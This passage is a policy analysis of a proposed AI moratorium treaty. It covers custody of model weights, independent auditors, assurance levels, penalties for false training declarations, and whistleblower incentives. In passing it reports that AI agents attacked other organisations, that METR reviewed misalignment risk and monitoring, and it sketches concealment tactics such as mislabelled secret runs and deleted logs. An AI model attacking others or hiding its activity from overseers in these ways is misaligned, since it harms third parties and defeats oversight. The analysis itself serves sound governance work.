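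No leading company has promised that much for all its current models. Anthropic designed its 2025 protections to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly Level 4 across the industry for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, but does not commit the company to reaching it alone. An earlier version promised to pause development if the required protections were not ready. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if competitors match them, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. That objection would not apply to an exempted run, because the authority could require Level 4 from every developer.

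The same policy suggests that companies need not treat countries or firms within a credible safety regime as threats to each other's weights. Under the MIRI draft, the list of threats would then exclude the United States and China, the two governments best able to steal a model. An exempted developer should therefore prepare for theft by treaty members too.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* introduced a "Level 2+" for misuse risks, which consists of RAND's Level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The previous version reserved Level 4 for models that could do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams, as iTnews reported in *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. OpenAI's framework includes encrypting the weights and requiring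 approval from several people, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports a working prototype that could help with custody declarations. It checks whether the answers from Anthropic's public service come from a particular set of weights, mainly to detect attackers who modify a model after training. An authority could use such a check to confirm that doctors are getting answers from the declared model, not a version with undeclared post-training. Anthropic also plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, though its trial of extreme security measures mostly left out physical security. It aims to complete most of a broader list of security improvements by July 2027.

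### What to do with the weights

The exemption should specify before training what will happen to the weights. There are four main options.

Deletion is the safest outcome if the developer is honest, but the public would lose the medical model that justified the run. Deletion would also destroy evidence. If inspectors find on day 200 that the data declaration was false, they will need the checkpoints to work out what the model learned. Deletion is best suited to intermediate checkpoints and trial models, after the period for questions ends.

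Sealed storage preserves the evidence and lets the authority approve the model later, for example once better safety tests are available. The main risk is that a state could leave the treaty, seize the cabinet holding the weights and run the model on a single server within minutes. Encrypting the weights and dividing the key would prevent this, as long as nobody had kept an unencrypted copy.

Supervised use lets doctors benefit from the model while its weights stay in the declared hall. It requires permanent staff, and the weights could leak for as long as the service runs. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a stolen model may be worthless if the theft takes years, because newer models will have overtaken it. A moratorium would weaken that protection by slowing the development of newer models. Permission for supervised use should therefore expire every year unless the authority renews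 it, and the authority should lower the data limit if thieves find ways to compress the weights further.

Releasing the weights would make the model available to every hospital, including those that cannot send patient records to a distant data centre, but nobody could reverse the release. Custody declarations would become pointless, and anyone could retrain the model. Fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens would take about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which is roughly 1% of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold and under six hours' work for sixteen unmonitored H100s. Careful filtering of the training data might make retraining less dangerous, but a medical model whose training data includes 12,000 virology papers is a poor candidate for release.

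For the example run, supervised use of the finished model and sealed storage of the checkpoints until day 410 seem best. If hospitals need a model they can run themselves, the developer could apply to release a smaller model distilled from the finished one. The authority could test the smaller model separately for dangerous knowledge.

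## Independent auditors of declarations

An independent auditor is a firm or non-profit that examines a declaration and signs an opinion on it. It could read the company's bills for rented chips, the minutes of its project meetings and the records behind each declared figure, whereas inspectors at the declared hall can't see what the rest of the company is doing. If a team in another city secretly trained the day-40 checkpoint of the example run further, every chip and seal in the hall could still be in order, but an auditor would have a better chance than the inspectors of noticing the extra training.

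An auditor can certify how the company produced its declaration and whether it left anything out, whereas state inspectors mostly confirm what is at the site. A developer may be more willing to show its records to a private firm than to a rival government. But a private firm can't guard a building, and neither the United States nor China is likely to rely solely on a firm from the other country, so auditors would work alongside inspectors.

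### An audit of the example run

The auditor would start when the developer gives its first notice, on day −90. It would deliver one opinion before the authority's decision on day −30 and another with the full account on day 135.

The contract first sets the audit's scope. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's findings can be correct for the model examined but wrong for the company as a whole, because a developer usually has many checkpoints, internal models and customised versions. For the example run, the auditor should have to determine whether the declared figures are true, whether the company did any other training that it should have declared, and whether it kept to the conditions of its exemption. The auditor should settle its tests and pass marks before it sees any results, but remain free to widen the scope if it finds something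 odd.

Auditors would have access to compute records, incident reports, internal risk assessments and private interviews with staff. They could work on the developer's premises, using monitored computers. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using "clean teams", as companies do in mergers. These are small groups who see the secrets but take no part in decisions where they could misuse them.

Nobody could check every job on every computer, so the auditor would take samples. Suppose the developer has another 10,000 H100s at other sites. Over the 45 days of the run, those chips would provide 10.8 million chip-hours. A secret post-training run of 10^23 FLOP would use about 70,000 of them at 40% utilization, or 0.65% of the total. If the auditor picked 461 chip-hours at random and traced each to a job, it would have a 95% chance of picking at least one from the secret run. Picking jobs at random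 would work much less well. If the log listed 3,000 jobs, including the secret run, a sample of 461 jobs would have only a 15% chance of including it.

The log must also cover all the company's chips, so the auditor would first compare it with the state's chip register and the bills from cloud companies. The auditor would then have to recognise the secret job, which the developer would presumably have labelled as something harmless. The auditor would learn more from opening the job's checkpoint than from reading its label.

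### Opinions and refusals to certify

Financial auditors use four kinds of opinion, which would suit declarations too.

| Opinion | Meaning | Possible reason in the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The declaration is true in all important respects | Every figure matches the records |
| Qualified | It is true except for a stated item | The compute total is right, but 7 × 10^22 FLOP has no explanation |
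| Adverse | It is false or misleading as a whole | The developer left out the model trained from the day-40 checkpoint |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence | The developer withheld its bills for rented chips |

A disclaimer is the easiest of these opinions for a dishonest developer to exploit, because "no opinion" sounds milder than "false". Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as auditing standards already provide. For an exempted run, a disclaimer should have the same immediate effect as an adverse opinion. If the auditor issued it before training, the run would not start, and if the auditor issued it after training, inspectors would seal the weights until the authority decided what to do.

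The developer should see the auditor's draft report before it is final so that it can correct factual errors, and its objections should go into the final record. If the developer still disagrees, the authority could appoint a second auditor while the run or the model stays on hold. The developer should not be able to dismiss the first auditor and hire a more agreeable one. An auditor that resigns should have to tell the authority why.

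A review from May 2026 shows how corrections might work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, examined a section on the danger of AI automating research in Anthropic's February risk report. It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. After discussing changes with Anthropic, METR published both its original review and an updated one, with an account of the differences. The authority should also keep both versions of a corrected declaration. Otherwise a developer could submit a false one and replace it without consequence if the auditor noticed.

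### Four levels of assurance

Audits vary greatly in how much they can rule out. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", with very uncertain estimates of cost.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Undeclared runs; any deliberate concealment |
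| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training logs and data, compute records, staff from several departments | Secret runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and surprise inspections, with several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

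At Level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. At Level 2, they repeat some of the company's tests and check that staff follow its written policies, but they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A Level 3 auditor could report that it had seen every major run and that the compute records ruled out any undeclared run above an agreed size. Level 4 audits should be reliable even when the audited party is rich and determined to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues have in mind their use in agreements between the United States and China.

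They recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They do not consider the two higher levels feasible yet, for three reasons. Auditors can't be sure they have seen everything, because an engineer can carry weights out on a USB stick. The information that would reassure outsiders is often what a company most needs to protect. A finding can also go out of date within days, since switching off a single safety feature may completely change a model's risk.

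In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought Level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and Level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. The date for Level 4 now looks too early, because Level 4 depends on tamper-resistant chip meters that are still well over a year away.

An exempted run needs more than a Level 2 audit, because the moratorium gives the developer a reason to deceive. For now, the authority could combine a Level 2 audit of the company with state inspectors at the hall, the site with the most computing power. The inspectors would supply some parts of Level 4, such as hardware tests and unannounced visits. This arrangement would be weakest at the company's other sites.

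### Auditors and evaluators in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a promise to use outside auditors or evaluators. In early December they agreed on dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then.

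The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so some auditors may begin without a settled standard. The authority would need to write the standard before auditors begin checking declarations.

Anthropic has gone further than the Accord requires. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. Six METR employees have company equipment and desks, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can make them remove some sensitive details.

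METR's next published review, on 20 October, did not use this access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They could not confirm that safeguards or alignment training kept the risk low, and they were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to block the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

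This was a sensible opinion given the limited evidence, but an authority could not accept it as certification. An auditor that has read only the declaration can judge whether its argument is coherent, but can say little about whether its facts are true.

METR had much more access for two reports published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An audit should bring out specific disagreements like this. The companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was harder for outsiders to judge because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed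 which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In all these arrangements, the company still chooses its own auditor. The best evidence on why this matters comes from Gujarat, India, where highly polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial run with the regulator. Of 473 plants, 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The other 233 were randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and independent engineers repeated a random 20% of their readings soon afterwards. In the second year, these auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

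Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report that a plant complied when it did not. Plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives mattered more than who the auditors were.

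### How far the result applies to AI

The conflict of interest is much the same. An exempted developer also has a limit to stay under, and an auditor who wants its business next year has a reason to accept an understated figure. But the trial changed several things at once, so it can't show that random assignment would work without central payment and repeat measurements, and an authority should adopt all three.

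Random assignment needs a large enough pool of auditors. If five firms could audit an exempted run and two had recently advised the developer, only three would be left, and the developer would have a one-in-three chance of getting the same auditor as last time. The developer would soon know all three well. Even so, random assignment would stop the developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with more work.

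Measurements of a training run are also harder to repeat than measurements of emissions. Engineers can return to a chimney and take another sample, but they can't observe a finished training run again. The closest they can get is to re-run segments of the training, if the developer has kept its checkpoints. Two honest experts may also disagree about whether a model is dangerous, whereas two emission readings should roughly match.

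When there are few runs, the authority should spread its checks across all of them. If it fully repeated one in five of 20 audits a year, an auditor that signed one false certificate would have an 80% chance of escaping notice. If the authority instead rechecked 40 of the 200 items in every audit, it would have a 90% chance of finding at least one false item in an audit that contained ten.

The trial also tested whether auditors would report what they found, but not whether they could find something a company had worked hard to hide. Better incentives would make an AI auditor more honest but no better at finding a secret data centre.

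### Capture, expertise, false comfort and leaks

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss those supervisors.

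A treaty could give auditors authority by making their access a condition of the exemption. Social ties are harder to address in a small field. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company and impose waiting periods on people who move between companies and auditors. Where that would exclude too many experts, recent employees could disclose their connections and do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. That compromise seems acceptable for checking software, but not for interviewing former colleagues.

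There may not be enough auditors for even a modest number of exemptions. Auditing 20 runs a year, with a team of six on each from day −90 to day 135, would take about 74 full-time posts. Inspectors and capability testers would come from much the same pool. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics and combining specialist groups with large accounting firms. The authority should also grant only as many exemptions as can be properly audited, because a shortage of auditors would put pressure on them to do less.

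People may also read more into a certificate than it can support. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence. This objection applies fully to a statement that the finished model is safe, but less to most of a declaration, since a FLOP total or a list of copies is either right or wrong. An auditor should certify that the developer ran the day-27 tests properly and reported the scores accurately, and leave the decision about risk to the authority. The certificate should include its assurance level and lapse if the model, its safeguards or its location changes.

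Auditors could also leak secrets, especially if the same firm works for several competitors. Competitors can already share an evaluator, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did when they took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Assigning a separate team to each developer would reduce the risk, as would keeping working papers on the developer's premises. Cotra would nevertheless publish as much evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can distinguish good evaluators from those that are merely friendly to developers. For an exempted run, the developer could redact the public report, but the auditor would have the same right as METR to disclose what is missing. The developer should not be able to redact the copy that the authority reads on site.

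### Who should appoint, pay and be liable

The authority should appoint the auditor by lot from a list of accredited firms, after removing any with a conflict of interest. The developer and the two main states could object to a firm, but they would have to give reasons, and the authority would rule on the objection. Without these limits, two rival governments could strike every firm from the list.

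Developers should bear the cost through a fee based on the size of the run, paid into a fund that the authority controls. At Level 3 and above, Brundage and colleagues require the auditor's payment to come from a source other than the audited company. Auditors in other industries often have to keep each client below 10% or 15% of their total fees. An AI auditor with six equal clients would already get 17% from each, so a central fund is better here than a cap. The auditor's pay must not depend on its opinion, though a bonus for accuracy, as in Gujarat's second year, would be reasonable where a recheck can establish whether the auditor was right.

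The developer should remain liable for a false declaration even if an auditor has certified it. The auditor should be liable for fraud and for its own negligence, such as signing without taking the agreed samples, but not for all the harm a model causes. Audit firms are much smaller than AI developers, and Brundage and colleagues warn that unlimited liability could lead them to refuse to audit the riskiest systems. They favour legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, provided it is narrow enough that someone is always liable. That protection should also cover lawsuits brought by a developer over an honest refusal to certify.

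A separate body would need to check the auditors' work and withdraw accreditation when it is poor. The United States created one for financial auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. For exempted runs, several governments should appoint the body's board, with a majority from outside the AI and auditing industries. The body could also handle the rechecks, so that the staff who appoint an auditor do not also judge its work.

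## Penalties for false or incomplete declarations

An auditor or inspector can establish that a declaration is wrong, but a fair penalty also depends on why it is wrong. A developer who makes a spreadsheet mistake should receive a lighter penalty than one who hides a model.

### Telling a mistake from a lie

The table gives four ways in which the example run's declarations could go wrong, with evidence that would support each explanation.

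| What went wrong | In the example run | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The FLOP estimate leaves out 7 × 10^22 FLOP of discarded reinforcement learning attempts | The original spreadsheet gives the same wrong figure, and the job logs list the attempts under their real names |
| Late filing | The day-27 test results arrive four days late | The results match a hash from day 27, and the server log shows a crash |
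| Careless omission | The custody declaration leaves out a backup of the weights | Automatic software made the backup, and nobody has opened it |
| Deliberate falsehood | A team in another city trains the day-40 checkpoint further, and the developer denies that any such model exists | The team's jobs have false labels, managers discussed them in messages, and someone deleted logs |

A developer could file late because a server crashed or because it needed time to alter the results, and only a hash of the original results would distinguish the two. Omissions are harder to judge because an incomplete declaration may contain no false statements. The form should therefore require the developer to state that no copies or models exist beyond those declared, so that an executive who knew of others would have to sign a false statement.

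A pattern of errors can also help the authority distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate ones. If honest errors are equally likely to overstate or understate the compute, five in a row would all understate it only about 3% of the time. The authority should treat the deliberate destruction of required logs as severely as a false declaration. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide would do better to delete its records than to hand them over.

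### Penalties in existing law

The largest fines for AI developers are in the EU's AI Act, which sets out its penalties for general-purpose models in *Article 101*. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company for breaking the rules, refusing access to a model, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

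The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also forbids large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only large developers can be fined, even though the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers.

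New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Section 1421* (New York State Senate, 2026) contains the same ban as California's law, and *Section 1427* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations. Both states had considered penalties ten times as high. California's lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and New York's cut theirs from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

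Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully lie to the federal government about something material, or to hide a material fact by a trick or scheme. It applies regardless of a company's revenue or the size of its model.

| Law | Fault required | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
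| California SB 53 | None stated, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| US false-statement law | Knowledge and wilfulness | Usually five years in prison, plus a fine |

California's law would not cover the example run, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, far more than the run would use. The federal law would probably apply to an American developer. Under the MIRI draft, states report runs to the authority, so the developer would first give its figures to an American agency. The federal law might not apply to a lie told directly to an international inspector, so the treaty should require each state to make that a crime too.

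The Commission is preparing to use its new powers to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other organisations, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the Act's exclusion for research. If the requests were formal, a misleading reply could itself lead to a fine.

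### How large a fine would have to be

A fine will deter a developer that cares only about money if the fine, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from cheating:

Fine > gain ÷ chance of detection

If a developer could gain $1 billion from a secret model and had a 20% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion to deter it. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. That would be enough only if the chance of detection were above about 67%.

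The American state penalties are far too small to deter false declarations. If H100s rent for $2.50 an hour each, $1 million rents the example cluster for about four days. Even if detection were certain, a penalty of that size would be a minor business expense compared with a gain of $1 billion.

The formula assumes that a developer that gets caught keeps its gain. If the authority could also confiscate the whole gain, the fine would have to exceed only $4 billion at a 20% chance of detection, and the EU's maximum fine would be enough at any chance above 40%. Confiscation is therefore a valuable addition to a fine, but it is difficult when the gain is a file that someone may have copied.

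Detection also has to lead to a penalty. If political vetoes blocked half of all cases, a 20% chance of detection would mean only a 10% chance of a penalty, and the necessary fine would double to $10 billion. Turnover can also be a poor basis for a fine. A company set up for a single exempted run might have had no turnover in the previous year, so its maximum fine in the EU would be €15 million unless the Commission could count its parent company's turnover.

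### When the prize is strategic

Fines work badly when a secret model could give its owner a lasting military or economic advantage. If the developer valued that advantage at $500 billion and had a 20% chance of being caught, a fine would have to reach $2.5 trillion to deter it, which almost no company could pay. A government that wanted the model could also reimburse the developer. Nor could a fine undo the harm if the model helped someone cause a pandemic.

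Personal liability is harder for a government or company to offset, because neither can serve an executive's prison sentence. After the Enron scandal, the United States required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying a false one. For the example run, the chief executive and the heads of training and security could sign the declaration. They should have to make reasonable inquiries first, because otherwise the company could deliberately keep them uninformed. But a state that had ordered the fraud would be unlikely to prosecute the people who carried it out.

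The MIRI draft requires states to penalise restricted research, but it does not expressly require penalties for individuals who sign false declarations. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might consider extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. An international court could then try people whose own governments protected them, if it could arrest them. An ordinary criminal offence would suit most false declarations better, because a crime against humanity would be an extreme charge for misreporting a FLOP total.

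Losing access to chips directly limits a developer's ability to cheat again. At the 2025 prices in the MIRI draft, the example cluster's 4,096 chips would cost about $128 million, much less than the fines discussed above, but under a moratorium the developer could not easily replace them because the authority would have to approve every transfer. A ban on further exemptions would have a similar effect without taking chips away from other permitted work, such as running hospital software.

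Deleting the model would take away its value to the developer. There is some precedent. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models developed with its users' photos. Investigators would need the weights, so the authority should first seal the model and delete it only after the investigation and any appeal.

The best response to the secret day-40 model would combine prosecution of the people who signed the declaration, loss of the chips, a long ban on exemptions, and eventual deletion of the model. A modest fine and a corrected declaration would be enough for the forgotten backup if nobody had used the copy.

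### Penalties on states

The MIRI draft presumes that an unauthorised run above the limits aims at superintelligence, so the authority does not have to prove the developer's intent, which would be very difficult. But the draft does not specify whether a false declaration cancels an authorisation, or whether a run that exceeds its approved total is wholly or only partly unauthorised. Treating the example run as an attempt to build superintelligence because of its unapproved 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP would be absurd, but the draft gives the developer no explicit right to show that the run's purpose was harmless.

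The presumption should apply automatically only to undeclared models above the training limits and to runs that continue after an order to stop. For other false declarations, the authority should have to consider the developer's explanation before it decides whether the exemption still holds.

Under Article XI, a state that suspects another of a violation notifies that state, which must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, and Scher and colleagues shortened the deadline because AI develops so quickly. A cluster can still do a lot of training in five days, so an exempted run should pause while its state prepares an answer to a serious allegation.

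If the answer does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can help clarify the facts and may approve a challenge inspection. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, restrict the state's AI activities, make it give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions". However, because the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself.

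Article XII lets any member state take protective action without the council's approval if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or is about to. The action could be a cyberattack, the seizure of chips or a military strike on a data centre. It must be necessary and proportionate, and except in an emergency, measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first. The state must publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping as soon as security permits. It must not use the action to seize territory or change a government, and other members agree not to retaliate if it follows the rules.

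The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but a council member could presumably block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. Together with the presumption about superintelligence, this makes it too easy for a rival to treat a disputed FLOP total as grounds for an attack. Scher and colleagues reply that states already have a right to self-defence, and that explicit rules make deterrence clearer and misuse less likely. That argument is reasonable when applied to secret data centres that refuse inspection. But at an exempted site, inspectors are already present and can confirm that the chips have stopped. The treaty should rule out force against such a site as long as the state obeys stop orders and lets the inspectors work.

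### How the IAEA treated South Korea and Iran

Two nuclear cases show how much the response to a false declaration can depend on cooperation and politics. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched uranium and tried to separate plutonium without declaring the work. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes experiments in 2000 that produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. Enrichment averaged about 10% and reached 77%, compared with less than 5% in the fuel for most power reactors. In the plutonium experiment, in 1982, scientists dissolved a small fuel assembly that South Korea later reported as discarded and never irradiated.

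IAEA samples from 1997 contained traces of plutonium, but South Korea did not acknowledge the plutonium experiment until March 2004. It also refused two requests to visit its laser research centre and continued to deny that the enrichment research there used nuclear material. It disclosed the uranium experiments in August 2004, in its first declaration under a stricter inspection agreement, and said that the government had discovered them only in June.

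The IAEA's board concluded in November 2004 that South Korea's failure to report was "of serious concern". But it noted that the quantities were small and that there was no sign of continuing work, and it welcomed the country's cooperation (IAEA 2004). The board did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance or refer it to the UN Security Council.

The IAEA reported in November 2003 that Iran had also failed to declare enrichment and plutonium work. In September 2005 the agency's board found that these failures amounted to non-compliance. Its resolution also cited Iran's history of concealment and a lack of confidence that its programme was peaceful. The IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) records 22 votes in favour, including South Korea's, one against and 12 abstentions. Russia and China opposed referring Iran to the Security Council, according to Dawn's *IAEA refers Iran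 to Security Council*. The board nevertheless reported Iran to the council in February 2006, and the council imposed sanctions that December.

Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that South Korea had admitted to every kind of violation found in Iran up to 2003. South Korea had used 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium in its undeclared enrichment experiments, and Iran had used 8 kilograms. The charge of a double standard is partly fair, because South Korea had also given false reports and denied its work for years. But Iran was building a large enrichment plant and wanted to continue, which made its past concealment more worrying.

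The authority should decide whether a declaration was false separately from deciding the penalty. The same false statement should lead to the same published finding in every country, while the scale of the violation and the state's cooperation should affect only the penalty. The authority's technical staff should be able to publish the facts even if the Executive Council cannot agree on a response. Otherwise, a powerful state could avoid both the penalty and any official record of its false declaration.

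### Leniency for corrections

A developer that discovers its own violation will compare the cost of reporting it with the expected cost of silence. With a $5 billion fine and a 20% chance of detection, silence costs $1 billion on average, so reporting would be much cheaper if the penalty for self-reported violations were $200 million. If the chance of detection were only 2%, silence would cost $100 million on average, and reporting would be the more expensive choice. The authority should therefore offer the largest reductions for violations it is least likely to find by itself.

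Existing laws encourage corrections in small ways. Developers can file amended incident reports in California and, under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*, in New York. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) allows a penalty of $1,000 for each day a large developer fails to correct false information about its ownership or contacts. A daily penalty is a good idea, but this amount is small, since it would rent the example cluster for only about six minutes.

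Leniency could also encourage developers to file false figures and correct them only when an inspection is near. A developer should get the full penalty reduction only if it reports the whole violation before the authority asks about it or announces a related inspection. Under that rule, South Korea would have received little credit for admitting its plutonium experiment, because the IAEA had already found traces of it. South Korea could still have earned a smaller reduction for letting inspectors interview its scientists and take samples afterwards.

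A developer that confesses promptly should pay a smaller fine, and the people involved might be spared prosecution, but the developer should not be allowed to keep a dangerous model. If it voluntarily reported the secret day-40 model, inspectors would still seal the weights.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal violations that instruments and auditors miss. If 200 people know about the secret model and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87%. Adding a 20% chance of detection by other means raises the overall chance to 89%, and the fine needed to deter a $1 billion gain falls from $5 billion to about $1.1 billion. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a $50 billion turnover would then be enough. If only 20 people knew, the chance of a report would be about 18% at the same 1% rate, and probably lower because the developer would pick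 loyal staff.

California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. If such an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on their investigations. But lawmakers removed contractors from these protections. A technician who noticed a missing server might be covered only by California's general whistleblower law. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

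The MIRI draft's whistleblower rules are much broader. They protect contractors, suppliers, officials and family members as well as employees, and they cancel confidentiality agreements that would prevent a report. They also treat retaliation as a treaty violation, which the Executive Council could penalize like any other. The offer of asylum extends to whistleblowers' families.

The draft mentions incentives but does not set a financial reward. Scher and colleagues note that states could pay whistleblowers, but that others might see this as paying citizens to betray their own countries. American financial regulators already pay people whose information leads to large penalties, usually between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Ten percent of a $1 million fine would be only $100,000, too little to make up for losing a career at an AI company. Ten percent of a $5 billion fine would be $500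 million, far more than most people would need to make up for that loss.

Rewarding an employee with a share of the fine could also tempt them to delay reporting until the violation became more serious. A fixed reward, perhaps ten years' salary, would avoid this if the authority reduced it for anyone who delayed without good reason. The authority should pay only after confirming the report, and should exclude people who planned the violation. The money should come from a central fund, because a violation by a state may not lead to a fine. For someone reporting their own government, asylum and a safe way out of the country would probably matter more than the money.
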